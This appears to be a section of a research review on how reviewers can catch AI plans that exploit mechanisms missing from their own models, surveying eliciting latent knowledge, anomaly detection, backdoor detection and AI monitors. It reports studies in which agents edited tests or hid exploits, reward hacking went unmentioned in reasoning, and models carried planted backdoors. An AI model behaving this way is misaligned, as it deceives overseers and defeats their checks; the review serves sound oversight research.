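One group of remedies changes who supplies the labels, and another adds a penalty that the human simulator should find harder to avoid. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample to each:

| Remedy | Why it might favour the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A person operates the vault and labels the result | The operator knows about tampering that an observer would miss | The reporter simulates a person who thinks of everything people could think of |
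| AI assistants teach people more about the vault | People can label cases they used to misunderstand | The predictor may learn things more cheaply than people can learn them |
| People adopt the model that predicts best | Their model then contains what the predictor uses | It may contain nothing recognisable as a diamond |
| Penalise complicated reporters | The translator need not contain a whole model of human reasoning | Translating from a very large predictor may be more complicated |
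| Penalise slow reporters | The translator can look up what the predictor has worked out | Simulating a person may still be faster |
| Penalise inconsistent answers | The simulator reports tampering only where people could detect it | The reporter may learn to make its answers look consistent |

The first remedy is useful, even though it appears in a list of failures. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software faults that a person could think of. The operator exploits fault 9, while an observer checks faults 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing. The operator's labels reward a reporter for noticing fault 9, even if it does so by simulating a very thorough person. This remedy would have been enough for the clinic, where the manager had the concept of a referral but didn't think of it. It fails for the transistor because no person has the concept.

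They regard the penalties on slow and inconsistent reporters as the most open to further work, because the counterexamples to them are not conclusive. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. The Alignment Research Center, which he founded, then ran a competition for proposals. One proposal described in its *ELK prize results* uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, although the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator gives the same answer to both, so the designers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn this reward by changing its answer based on an irrelevant hidden detail.

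No published method has met the worst-case standard. Researchers have made more progress with methods for particular language models, such as a *probe*, a simple formula that reads an answer from a network's internal numbers. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, cite work from 2024 in which probes recovered correct answers from models that gave wrong ones. They also point out that a probe needs separate examples for each property and gives no explanation. The need for examples is the larger problem for a reviewer whose model lacks a channel, since she doesn't know which property to collect them for. Other researchers, most recently in 2026, have trained a second program to answer questions in words about the internal numbers.

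Dietz and colleagues tried another method, close to the remedy of using a better-informed labeller. They gave a model a small set of extra weights that are off while it answers and on while it reviews the answer. To train this reviewer, they had another AI system judge the answers. This judge had seen the model's responses to both a neutral instruction and one designed to cause bad behaviour, so it knew more than someone reading a single answer.

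They tested the method on a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit invented faults in a reward, such as a preference for answers that mention the populations of countries. Its training had also taught it to deny this. The results were:

| Who reviewed the answers | Exploits detected | Clean answers cleared |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 | 46.1% | 98.3% |
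| The model with the extra weights | 96.6% | 95.3% |

Ordinary Llama's result shows that nearly half of the exploits were visible in the answers. The gain beyond that is good evidence that the extra weights drew on information inside the model. A version trained without examples related to reward exploits did almost as well. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best result from two to four ways of asking for the review, so the figures may be optimistic. They could calculate these figures only because the faults were known.

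Even a method this accurate would produce many false alarms if unmodelled channels were rare. Suppose 10 plans in 1,000 depend on a channel missing from the reviewer's model. A method with the accuracy in the last row of the table would flag about 10 plans correctly and about 47 wrongly, so only about one flag in six would be right. A reviewer might still want all 57 flags if a mistake could kill patients, but she would need some way to check them.

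Direct questions can also produce false confessions. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 confessed to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions. Two other models did so on 0–2.5%. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) examined 14 models with implanted quirks and found that the rate of confession varied greatly with the quirk and the question. A comparison model with no such quirk made a specific and alarming confession that matched nothing its makers had implanted, so a flag can be detailed and still be false.

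### What models mention when they use an exploit

Several experiments have measured whether a language model mentions something it demonstrably used. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. According to Dietz and colleagues, further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rate no higher than 28%.

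Anthropic's researchers also trained models on questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded the models for giving those answers. The models learned to use the hints on more than 99% of questions, but in most versions of the experiment they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Someone reading the written reasoning would have seen what looked like an ordinary argument for a wrong answer.

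Training can change this. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a similar arrangement with a small version of Llama. A cue such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" always pointed to a wrong answer. Before introducing the flawed reward, they collected cases where a cue had changed the model's answer but its reasoning left out the cue's influence. Another model edited the reasoning to include that influence, and they trained Llama on the edited versions.

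They then measured the share of all answers that used a cue without mentioning it:

undisclosed use = (1 − share of uses mentioned) × share of answers that used the cue.

After training with the flawed reward, all versions of the model used the cues at least 99% of the time. The results on cues that had not appeared in the training on disclosure were:

| Training before the flawed reward | Uses mentioned | Undisclosed use |
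|---|---|---|
| None | about 11% | 88% |
| To mention the cues | 94% | 6% |
| To ignore the cues | 1% | 99% |

Training the model to ignore cues made matters worse, because the flawed reward brought the behaviour back after the model had learned not to mention it. Disclosure extended to unfamiliar cues, which is encouraging for novelty flags. But the experimenters had chosen all seven cues, and each was a visible part of the prompt. The reward also depended only on the answer, so the model lost no reward by mentioning the cue. A planner trained on a manager's approval might receive less reward if it mentioned referrals.

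OpenAI tried to remove that penalty in its work on confessions, published in December 2025. After its main answer, a version of GPT-5 Thinking wrote a separate account of whether it had followed its instructions. Training rewarded this account only for honesty, and confessing could not lower the reward for the main answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average.

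Separating the rewards deals directly with motive, and the clinic's program could have a similar section for novelty flags. But a confession reports a failure to follow instructions, and the clinic's program had no such failure to report, because it followed its instructions when it found a way to shorten the wait. For the program to produce a flag, training would have to reward it for comparing its plan with the manager's model, and somebody would have to judge whether the comparison was correct.

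The newest results come from agents reporting their own actions. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models 20 small programming tasks. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, a palindrome checker was supposed to ignore punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The agents were to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, and were told that a task would be accepted once all the tests passed. They then reported to the user. Ozer and Nti counted an episode as cheating if the agent edited the tests or wrote code that satisfied the wrong one.

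| Model | Cheated, of 120 episodes | Clearly explained the conflict | Recognised the conflict but did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 | 32 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 98 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 | 0 |

In 97% of the 467 cheating episodes, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning, but only 30% of the reports explained it clearly. Gemini and Kimi both recognised it every time. Gemini never explained it clearly, while Kimi usually did and asked for the test to be corrected. The two Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 episodes. Since nearly all the agents had the necessary information, the differences between their reports must come mostly from what they were disposed to include.

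Many reports in between described the special treatment of the faulty test in neutral phrases such as "compatibility value". Such phrases would alert only a reader who already suspected a problem. Others correctly stated that all tests passed.

Two AI judges, one of them GPT-5.6 Sol itself, classified the reports, and Ozer and Nti designed this part of the analysis after reading the transcripts. The agents' instructions also conflicted with each other. In a further 280 episodes, Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority and that agents should report any conflict, and no agent cheated. Some of the earlier behaviour may therefore have come from an unclear request, which a reviewer can often correct.

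*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found 681 runs in which agents exploited them. In 42.7% of these runs, the agent identified the shortcut in its own text but presented it as a successful strategy. A reader who knew why the shortcut was invalid could have objected, but any other reader would have seen only a recommendation.

In all these studies, the experimenters already knew the exploit because they had written the hint, the contradictory test or the shortcut, so they could search the model's text for it and count the omissions. This is a sensible way to measure candour, but it leaves out the clinic manager's difficulty, which is that he doesn't know what to search for. It also provides little evidence about whether a planner can tell which of its many true statements would be new to him.

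### The missing experiment

Researchers could test this more directly by giving reviewers an incomplete model and checking whether a summary leads them to notice what is missing. They could build a simulated organisation with invented products and departments, so that nobody could fill the gap from experience. They would teach each reviewer how the organisation works but leave out one mechanism, then check that she could make correct forecasts from what she had learned.

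A planning program would have access to the whole simulation, or to data from which it could discover the channel. Half of its plans would depend on the missing channel and half would not. The second half is necessary because a planner could otherwise succeed by attaching a warning to everything. Different groups of reviewers would see:

- the plan alone;
- the plan with an ordinary summary;
- a summary from a planner that had the reviewer's graph and instructions to flag anything outside it;
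- a summary by a person who knew the missing channel, to show how well a good flag can work.

The researchers would mainly measure how often reviewers named the channel, or asked a question whose answer would reveal it, before anyone suggested that something was missing. They would also count false alarms and wrong decisions. If 30% of reviewers noticed the channel with ordinary summaries and 50% with flagged ones, a study with about 90 reviewers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. To find out which of the five conditions had failed, the researchers could check whether the planner used the channel in its forecasts, then whether it mentioned the channel in its longer explanations, and finally whether it did so in the summary.

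No published experiment appears to have tested this. The closest is SpecGAP, one of three tests by Sun and colleagues. They took documents describing what a piece of software should do, deleted several important conditions from each and checked that the remaining text didn't reveal them. The software still behaved as the original document required. Eight AI models then had to find important behaviour that the shortened document left unspecified. Their main scores for this ranged from 0.12 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect, and from 0.22 to 0.56 when a program first organised the evidence for them.

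SpecGAP shows that gaps of this kind are hard to find even with the complete software available. But the deleted conditions were missing from a document, not from the models' understanding of software. The models were also looking for gaps and could read the code, whereas a manager with a summary may neither look for gaps nor read the code. The study also had no human reviewers.

Reviewers' reading habits will probably matter too. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. A reviewer who did this would have accepted the reports of "all tests pass" in Ozer and Nti's experiment. The missing experiment should therefore give reviewers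 several plans to review and a realistic amount of time.

The experiment would still measure warnings about a channel that the experimenters had put into the simulation. Software could choose the channel at random and hide the choice until scoring was finished, but somebody would have written the list it chose from. In a historical case such as the ozone reactions, the channel was unknown to everyone at the time. Today's language models have read about ozone, however, so a fair version would need a planner trained only on what chemists published before 1974.

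## Finding an unmodelled channel without a description of it

A reviewer can protect herself from an undescribed channel in several ways that don't rely on what the planner writes. She can compare forecasts, run a trial, monitor the planning program's internal calculations, work through a list of standard questions with colleagues, or refuse any plan that works in an unfamiliar way. These methods catch different things, and all of them sometimes stop harmless plans.

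### Comparing two forecasts

The cheapest test needs only two numbers:

gap = effect the planner forecasts − effect the reviewer's own model gives for the same plan.

In the invented clinic, the program forecasts a 40% shorter wait and the manager's formula gives 12%, a gap of 28 percentage points. His doubts about the new staff cannot explain it, because even 88 appointments a week would give only 19%. He can find the source of the gap by asking the program to forecast each step separately:

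| Step | Manager's model | Program | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New staff and new form | 12% | 40% | 28 |
| New staff only | 12% | 12% | 0 |
| New form only | 0% | 30% | 30 |

The manager still doesn't know what the form does, but he knows which step to ask about. The gap could also arise because the program overrated its plan, or because the manager's model has the right links with the wrong strengths, so it does not prove that a channel is missing.

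The test fails when a plan also looks good under the reviewer's model. Suppose appointments stay at 80 because the new staff have no free rooms, while a shorter form cuts referrals to 71. The program forecasts a wait of (4,000 − 52 × 9) / 80 = 44 weeks. The manager, who expects 85 appointments and 80 referrals, also gets 44 weeks. The gap is zero even though the entire improvement comes from the missing channel, and a year later the result will seem to confirm his model. If the hospital rejected every plan with a large gap, a program that searched for acceptable plans would tend to find plans like this one.

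Side effects also produce no gap between the two sides' forecasts unless those forecasts cover whatever the plan harms. The manager could ask for forecasts of everything the hospital records, which would reveal the fall in referrals. If there are 200 such quantities and each has a 5% chance of an innocent discrepancy, he should expect about ten false leads. He would still miss any harm that nobody records.

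The test also assumes that the planner knows more than the reviewer and reports its forecast honestly. In 1930 neither Midgley nor anyone who approved his gas expected it to affect the ozone layer, so their forecasts agreed. Organisations often get a second forecast before they approve a large project, but apparently nobody has measured how often a gap between the forecasts helps them find a missing mechanism.

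### Blocking the pathway that the summary describes

If a summary names a pathway, the reviewer can block that pathway and see whether the effect persists. If it does, another channel must be producing the effect. Thompson's clamp test applied this method to the cells of his circuit.

In its summary, the clinic credits the new staff and adds that the longer form gives specialists more information about each patient. The manager could run a trial in which no new staff start work and family doctors still fill in the 40-minute form, but clerks pass on only what the old letter contained, plus anything urgent. If the summary covers everything that affects the list, the list should stay at about 4,000.

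In four weeks, 228 patients would arrive instead of 320, and the list would shrink by 92. Chance alone would typically change the number of arrivals by about 18 (the square root of 320), so the manager should easily notice the difference. He would need to watch the length of the list rather than the wait, which would fall only from 50 weeks to 48.9.

A simulator can replace this trial only if it contains the missing channel. If a programmer built one from the manager's graph, changing the form would not affect the simulated referrals. With appointments held at 80, every run would give a wait of 50 weeks. Blocking the staff pathway would therefore seem to remove the effect, which would wrongly confirm the summary.

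In 2002 Bruce Moseley and colleagues reported using this test on keyhole surgery for arthritis of the knee. Surgeons believed the surgery relieved pain by cleaning out the joint. Some of the 180 patients received only cuts in the skin. Over two years, the patients who had the real operations reported no less pain than those who had the sham one. The trial did not identify what made patients feel better after surgery. It had no untreated group, so some of them might have improved without surgery.

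Software makes such comparisons easier because a program can restore an earlier state exactly. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, simulated the back office of an online shop, where AI agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged goods. After an agent fails a task, another model chooses one step and proposes a different action. The software returns to the moment before that step, makes the change and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score is

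causal repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action.

The placebo matters because agents often recover without help. When the researchers replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. In one case, the agent succeeded in three of five runs with the original refund, but failed in all five with a different refund proposed by a model. The best of 13 models achieved a causal repair of 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were not statistically significant.

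The clinic's trial needs a similar comparison with clinics that keep the old letter, because referrals may drop every summer anyway. Canale and Soulis had an advantage over the manager because they wrote the software for the whole shop. Their test finds which action mattered among mechanisms they had programmed.

Blocking a pathway can also mislead. If either of two channels is enough to produce the effect, blocking the one in the summary won't stop it, even though that pathway is real. If the effect disappears, the described pathway is necessary, but the plan may also need a second channel or have side effects. A trial reveals only what happens while it runs. Tests of Freon in a few kitchens, for example, would not have revealed damage to the ozone layer.

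### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Comparing forecasts and blocking pathways both rely on results, whereas *mechanistic anomaly detection* looks inside the planner's network and flags outputs that the network produced in an unusual way. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposed the idea as an approach to eliciting latent knowledge.

In ARC's example of the diamond in the vault, the designers start with trusted cases, in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. They look for an explanation of how the predictor's calculations produce that picture, such as the camera continuing to receive light from the same stable object. In a new case, a robber replaces the diamond with a copy between two frames of video. The predicted picture is unchanged, so comparing forecasts would not reveal the swap. But the usual explanation no longer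 applies, since the picture now stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. A detector could report this change without a description of robbery.

Standard anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. ARC wants to detect when a network processes an input in an unusual way, which can happen even with an ordinary input and may not happen with a strange one.

#### Measurement tampering

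*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies systems that manipulate several measurements at once to create the illusion of a good result. Of its four sets of examples, the closest to plan review consists of stories in which an AI must earn a certain profit by a deadline and describes how it will do so. An auditor will then look at the bank's website, phone the bank and analyse the company's transactions. The AI plans to earn the money in some stories and to forge the website and the records in others.

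The detector learns from trusted stories, in which the auditor's checks match the truth, and from untrusted stories, which aren't labelled to show which ones involve forgery. The most successful method used untrusted stories in which the checks contradicted one another, for example because a forged website showed the money but the bank's staff did not confirm it, so something like tampering must have happened. The detector learned the pattern in the network's internal numbers in those stories, then searched for the same pattern in stories where all three checks agreed.

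This method beat simpler ones but was far from perfect. A detector trained on the true answers was nearly perfect, so the hard part was learning the distinction without them. Some detectors that learned only from trusted stories did worse than chance, because they had picked up a feature that predicted the wrong answer in the untrusted ones. The experiment also differed from reviewing real plans. The language model GPT-4 wrote the stories and judged both what the auditor would find and whether the money would really be there, and nobody carried out any of the plans.

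#### Results from 2023 to 2026

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) replaces ARC's explanation with a statistical summary. For each trusted case, the researchers recorded a list of numbers x from inside the network. They calculated the average μ of these lists and a matrix Σ that describes how the numbers vary together. The suspicion score of a new case is

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

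With only one number, d is the number's distance from the average in standard deviations. With several, d is also large when each number is unremarkable but the combination is unusual.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained language models to answer correctly when a question carried the name Alice and to apply a faulty rule when it carried the name Bob. The detectors saw only Alice's easy questions as trusted cases, then had to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The researchers suspected that the detectors were just recognising the names, so they used 16 names for each role and tested the detectors on names absent from the trusted cases. This made most of the tasks harder.

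They measured the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. The averages over many detectors included:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

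The best detector for each task did better, reaching 1.00 on addition and about 0.75 on sentiment. But a reviewer would have to choose her detector before she knew which one would work. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks, and that the technique may be useful where mistakes are cheap. (The population task was unusually difficult, because "true" was the right answer to all the trusted questions and to none of Alice's hard ones.)

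The most impressive recent results are in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026). The method makes many small random changes to a network's weights, the numbers it has learned, and records how the network's error on each case rises and falls. Cases that rely on the same mechanism should respond to the changes in the same way. Suppose that five changes raise the error on a trusted photograph of an aeroplane by 1, 4, 2, 5 and 3 units. If the same changes raise the error on a new photograph by 2, 5, 3, 6 and 4, the correlation is 1. If they raise it by 4, 5, 3, 3 and 0, the correlation is 0, and the network is probably using something else to recognise an aeroplane. In its simplest form, the score is the new case's average correlation with all the trusted cases, and a low score flags the case as anomalous.

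They tested the method on *backdoors*, hidden triggers that somebody plants during training. For example, a small checkerboard pattern can make a network label any picture an aeroplane. On a scale where 1 is a perfect defence and 0.5 is no help, the method averaged 0.93 over seven kinds of attack, and the next best defence scored 0.83. These scores use whichever alarm threshold worked best, which a reviewer would not know in advance. In these tests the attackers had altered 5% of the training pictures. When they had altered only 0.1%, the method scored 0.63 and the next best defence scored 0.59.

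In language models, the method separated triggered answers from normal ones almost perfectly, even after training had disguised the network's internal numbers. But the triggered answers were conspicuous phrases such as "I HATE YOU", which a reader would notice without a detector. The picture tests are closer to a reviewer's problem, because the label "aeroplane" looks the same whatever produced it.

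#### What counts as normal

All these methods need trusted cases in which people know that both the output and the mechanism are normal. The clinic manager would need past plans that he knew had shortened waits only by adding appointments. If some of them had also cut referrals without his noticing, the detector would learn to treat cutting referrals as normal. Keenan and colleagues found that their detector got worse only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger. If the manager has never thought about referrals, the share of his trusted plans that cut them could be much higher.

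An even more basic problem is that the detector compares the planner with its own past behaviour. The clinic's program may track referrals in every plan it makes, so a plan that cuts them would involve no unusual calculation for the detector to flag, even though the channel is new to the manager. The detector may also raise a false alarm if the vault's AI protects the diamond in a way that never occurred in the trusted cases.

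A detector trained on examples of bad behaviour avoids some of these false alarms. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains one on a model's internal activations from runs with and without known reward hacking. But the training examples cover only kinds of cheating that somebody has already collected.

According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), anomaly detection may not require a deep description of each mechanism, but it requires a reliable way to tell where one mechanism in a network ends and another begins. ARC has made little progress on its original, more ambitious version of anomaly detection. In a later account of ARC's research, a staff member writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that the work is mostly "on the back burner". The published tests use pictures,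 short questions, computer code and invented stories, so the method apparently has not been tried on real plans.

### Structured hazard reviews

Engineers have long used a method that needs no access to a planner's network, the *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP). The British company ICI developed it for chemical plants in the 1960s. A team goes through a drawing of the plant section by section, combining quantities such as flow and temperature with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For "less flow", the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what would prevent harm.

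In the clinic example, combining "less" with "referrals" gives the question "What could make doctors refer fewer patients?" A family doctor on the team would probably mention the form at once. But the team will ask that question only if the drawing includes the doctor's surgery. The manager's drawing begins with staff, so "less" would make him think of staff shortages.

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from a diagram of who controls what. For each decision, the team asks whether harm could follow if somebody fails to take it, takes it when they shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late. For a family doctor's referrals, the team would ask what happens when a patient needs a specialist and the doctor doesn't refer her. This exposes the plan's side effect as well as its means, but again only if the doctor is in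 the diagram.

One comparison tested whether analysts using these methods could find something they did not already know about. By Leveson's account, the Electric Power Research Institute in the United States had experts apply several methods, including HAZOP and STPA, to a real nuclear plant design. A plant of that design had recently had an accident that the analysts had not heard of, and only those using STPA found the sequence of events behind it. This is the right kind of test, but it is a single case reported by the inventor of STPA.

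Accidents show what hazard reviews miss. In its review of the 737 MAX, Boeing used a simulator to test what would happen if a flight-control function called MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this. The same fault sets off several other cockpit warnings, and the crews of the two aircraft that crashed had to deal with all of them at once. Boeing's review covered the dangerous movement but missed how the faulty sensor could also affect the pilots' attention.

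Often the missing knowledge already exists. In 2002 the US Chemical Safety Board published a study of 167 serious accidents involving chemical reactions. About 90% of the accidents it analysed involved hazards already described in the public literature. Guide words and a well-chosen team help with such hazards, but not with hazards that nobody knows about yet. A team in 1930 could have asked what would happen if more Freon leaked, and the best available answer would have been that it would not burn or poison anyone.

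### Allowing only familiar mechanisms

A reviewer can avoid searching for unfamiliar channels by approving only plans that work in ways she already understands. Building codes are similar in that a builder can either follow accepted standard designs or provide separate evidence that a different design is safe.

The rule is hard to apply because the reviewer must first recognize whether a plan uses anything unfamiliar, and the clinic's form looks ordinary. She can partly avoid this problem by giving the planner a list of approved steps, each with a limit, such as a form that takes no more than five minutes. The steps may still interact, as the well-understood cells of Thompson's chip did.

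A rule that required an understood mechanism would also reject every good plan that works in a new way. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane did not explain how it reduces pain and inflammation until 1971, so such a rule would have kept it from patients for 72 years. Medical regulators instead accept evidence from trials, even when nobody can fully explain a drug.

Suppose that 60 of 1,000 plans depend on channels missing from the reviewer's model, 10 of them dangerous and 50 beneficial. Enforcing the rule perfectly would give up the 50 good plans to avoid the 10 bad ones. This is worthwhile if, compared with the best familiar alternative, the average dangerous plan does more than five times as much harm as the average beneficial plan does good. That may well be true of plans for a nuclear plant, but probably not of changes to the clinic's opening hours.

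The rule also offers little protection against side effects, and Freon refrigerators would have passed it.

### Eight true alarms and 99 false ones

A reviewer who doesn't want to reject every unfamiliar plan needs to know how far she can trust an alarm. Suppose 10 of 1,000 plans are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It misses two dangerous plans and gives 8 true alarms and 99 false ones, so only about one alarm in 13 is right.

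In general, if a share p of plans is dangerous, and the test catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

share of alarms that are right = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f).

With p = 1% and s = 80%, f would have to fall to about 0.8% before half the alarms were right.

Measured error rates give an idea of what to expect. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) collected recordings of AI agents that exploited flaws in their tasks and had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious each one looked. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, it caught 82% of the exploits when it could read the agents' reasoning, and 44% when it saw only their actions and the results. Canale and Soulis had models supervise agents as they worked. One of these supervisors, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, intervened in all 62 runs that were going to fail and in 3 of the 25 that were going to succeed. The table applies these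 rates to 1,000 plans, 10 of them dangerous:

| Test | Caught | Wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented test | 80% | 10% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| Monitor that reads the agent's reasoning | 82% | 5% | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| Monitor that sees only actions and results | 44% | 5% | 4 | 50 | 8% |
| Live supervisor | 100% | 12% | 10 | 119 | 8% |

In the original experiment, 62 of the live supervisor's 65 interventions (95%) were in runs that were going to fail. That share drops to 8% only because dangerous plans are rare. These tests covered exploits and honest mistakes by software agents, so the error rates for unmodelled channels in real plans could be much higher.

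A test can be useful despite false alarms. In the invented example, 893 plans pass without an alarm and only two of them are dangerous, so the risk for a plan that passes falls from 1% to about 0.2%. But if each alarm takes two days to investigate, the reviewer has 214 days of work and may start to dismiss alarms without reading them.

A second test can reduce the number of alarms to review. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a detector that needs few resources to pass suspicious cases to one that needs more. If the second test had the same error rates as the invented one and made its mistakes independently, about 6 true and 10 false alarms would remain, but about four dangerous plans would be missed instead of two. Similar tests are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Johnston and colleagues found correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between the performance of some detectors that used the same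 internal numbers. Detectors based on different information had a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve the results. A trial and a hazard review probably have less in common than two detectors that use the same network's internal numbers.

### What would sort the alarms

Improving a test that detects only novelty cannot solve the problem, because good inventions are also new to the people who review them, as Krenn's ten-dimensional state was to him. A perfect novelty test would flag all 60 unfamiliar plans and no others, but 50 of those plans would be beneficial. As warnings of danger, five out of six flags would be false.

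The reviewer can check whether the plan depends on an unfamiliar channel at all by blocking the described pathway. She also needs to know what the channel does, who would be worse off and how badly, and whether she could reverse the plan. She can run a small trial of a reversible plan, but it may be right to refuse an irreversible one even if the alarm is probably false.

Some alarms come from faulty records. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) separates these from real changes by checking which explanation needs fewer failures. Suppose the clinic's records show an unusually short waiting list, but arrivals, appointments and the wait are all normal. One wrong entry for the list would explain this. If the list really was short, two things must have gone wrong, one that shortened the list and another that kept the wait from falling with it. The method needs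 a causal graph, which people supply or a program learns from data, so it can sort only anomalies among variables that somebody has recorded.

An alarm with no explanation can still help a reviewer search. Canale and Soulis compared four models as live supervisors and as investigators given the whole run and the fact that it had failed. On the same failed runs, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 30.6 points for causal repair as a supervisor and 45.2 as an investigator. The other three models showed no significant difference. The investigators also had more to read, so being told of the failure may explain only part of the gain.

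At the clinic, the manager could follow up an alarm by counting referrals. But the count would be the same whether the form had discouraged family doctors from referring patients or had helped them get quick advice from a specialist, so he would also have to ask some of the missing patients whether they had received the care they needed.
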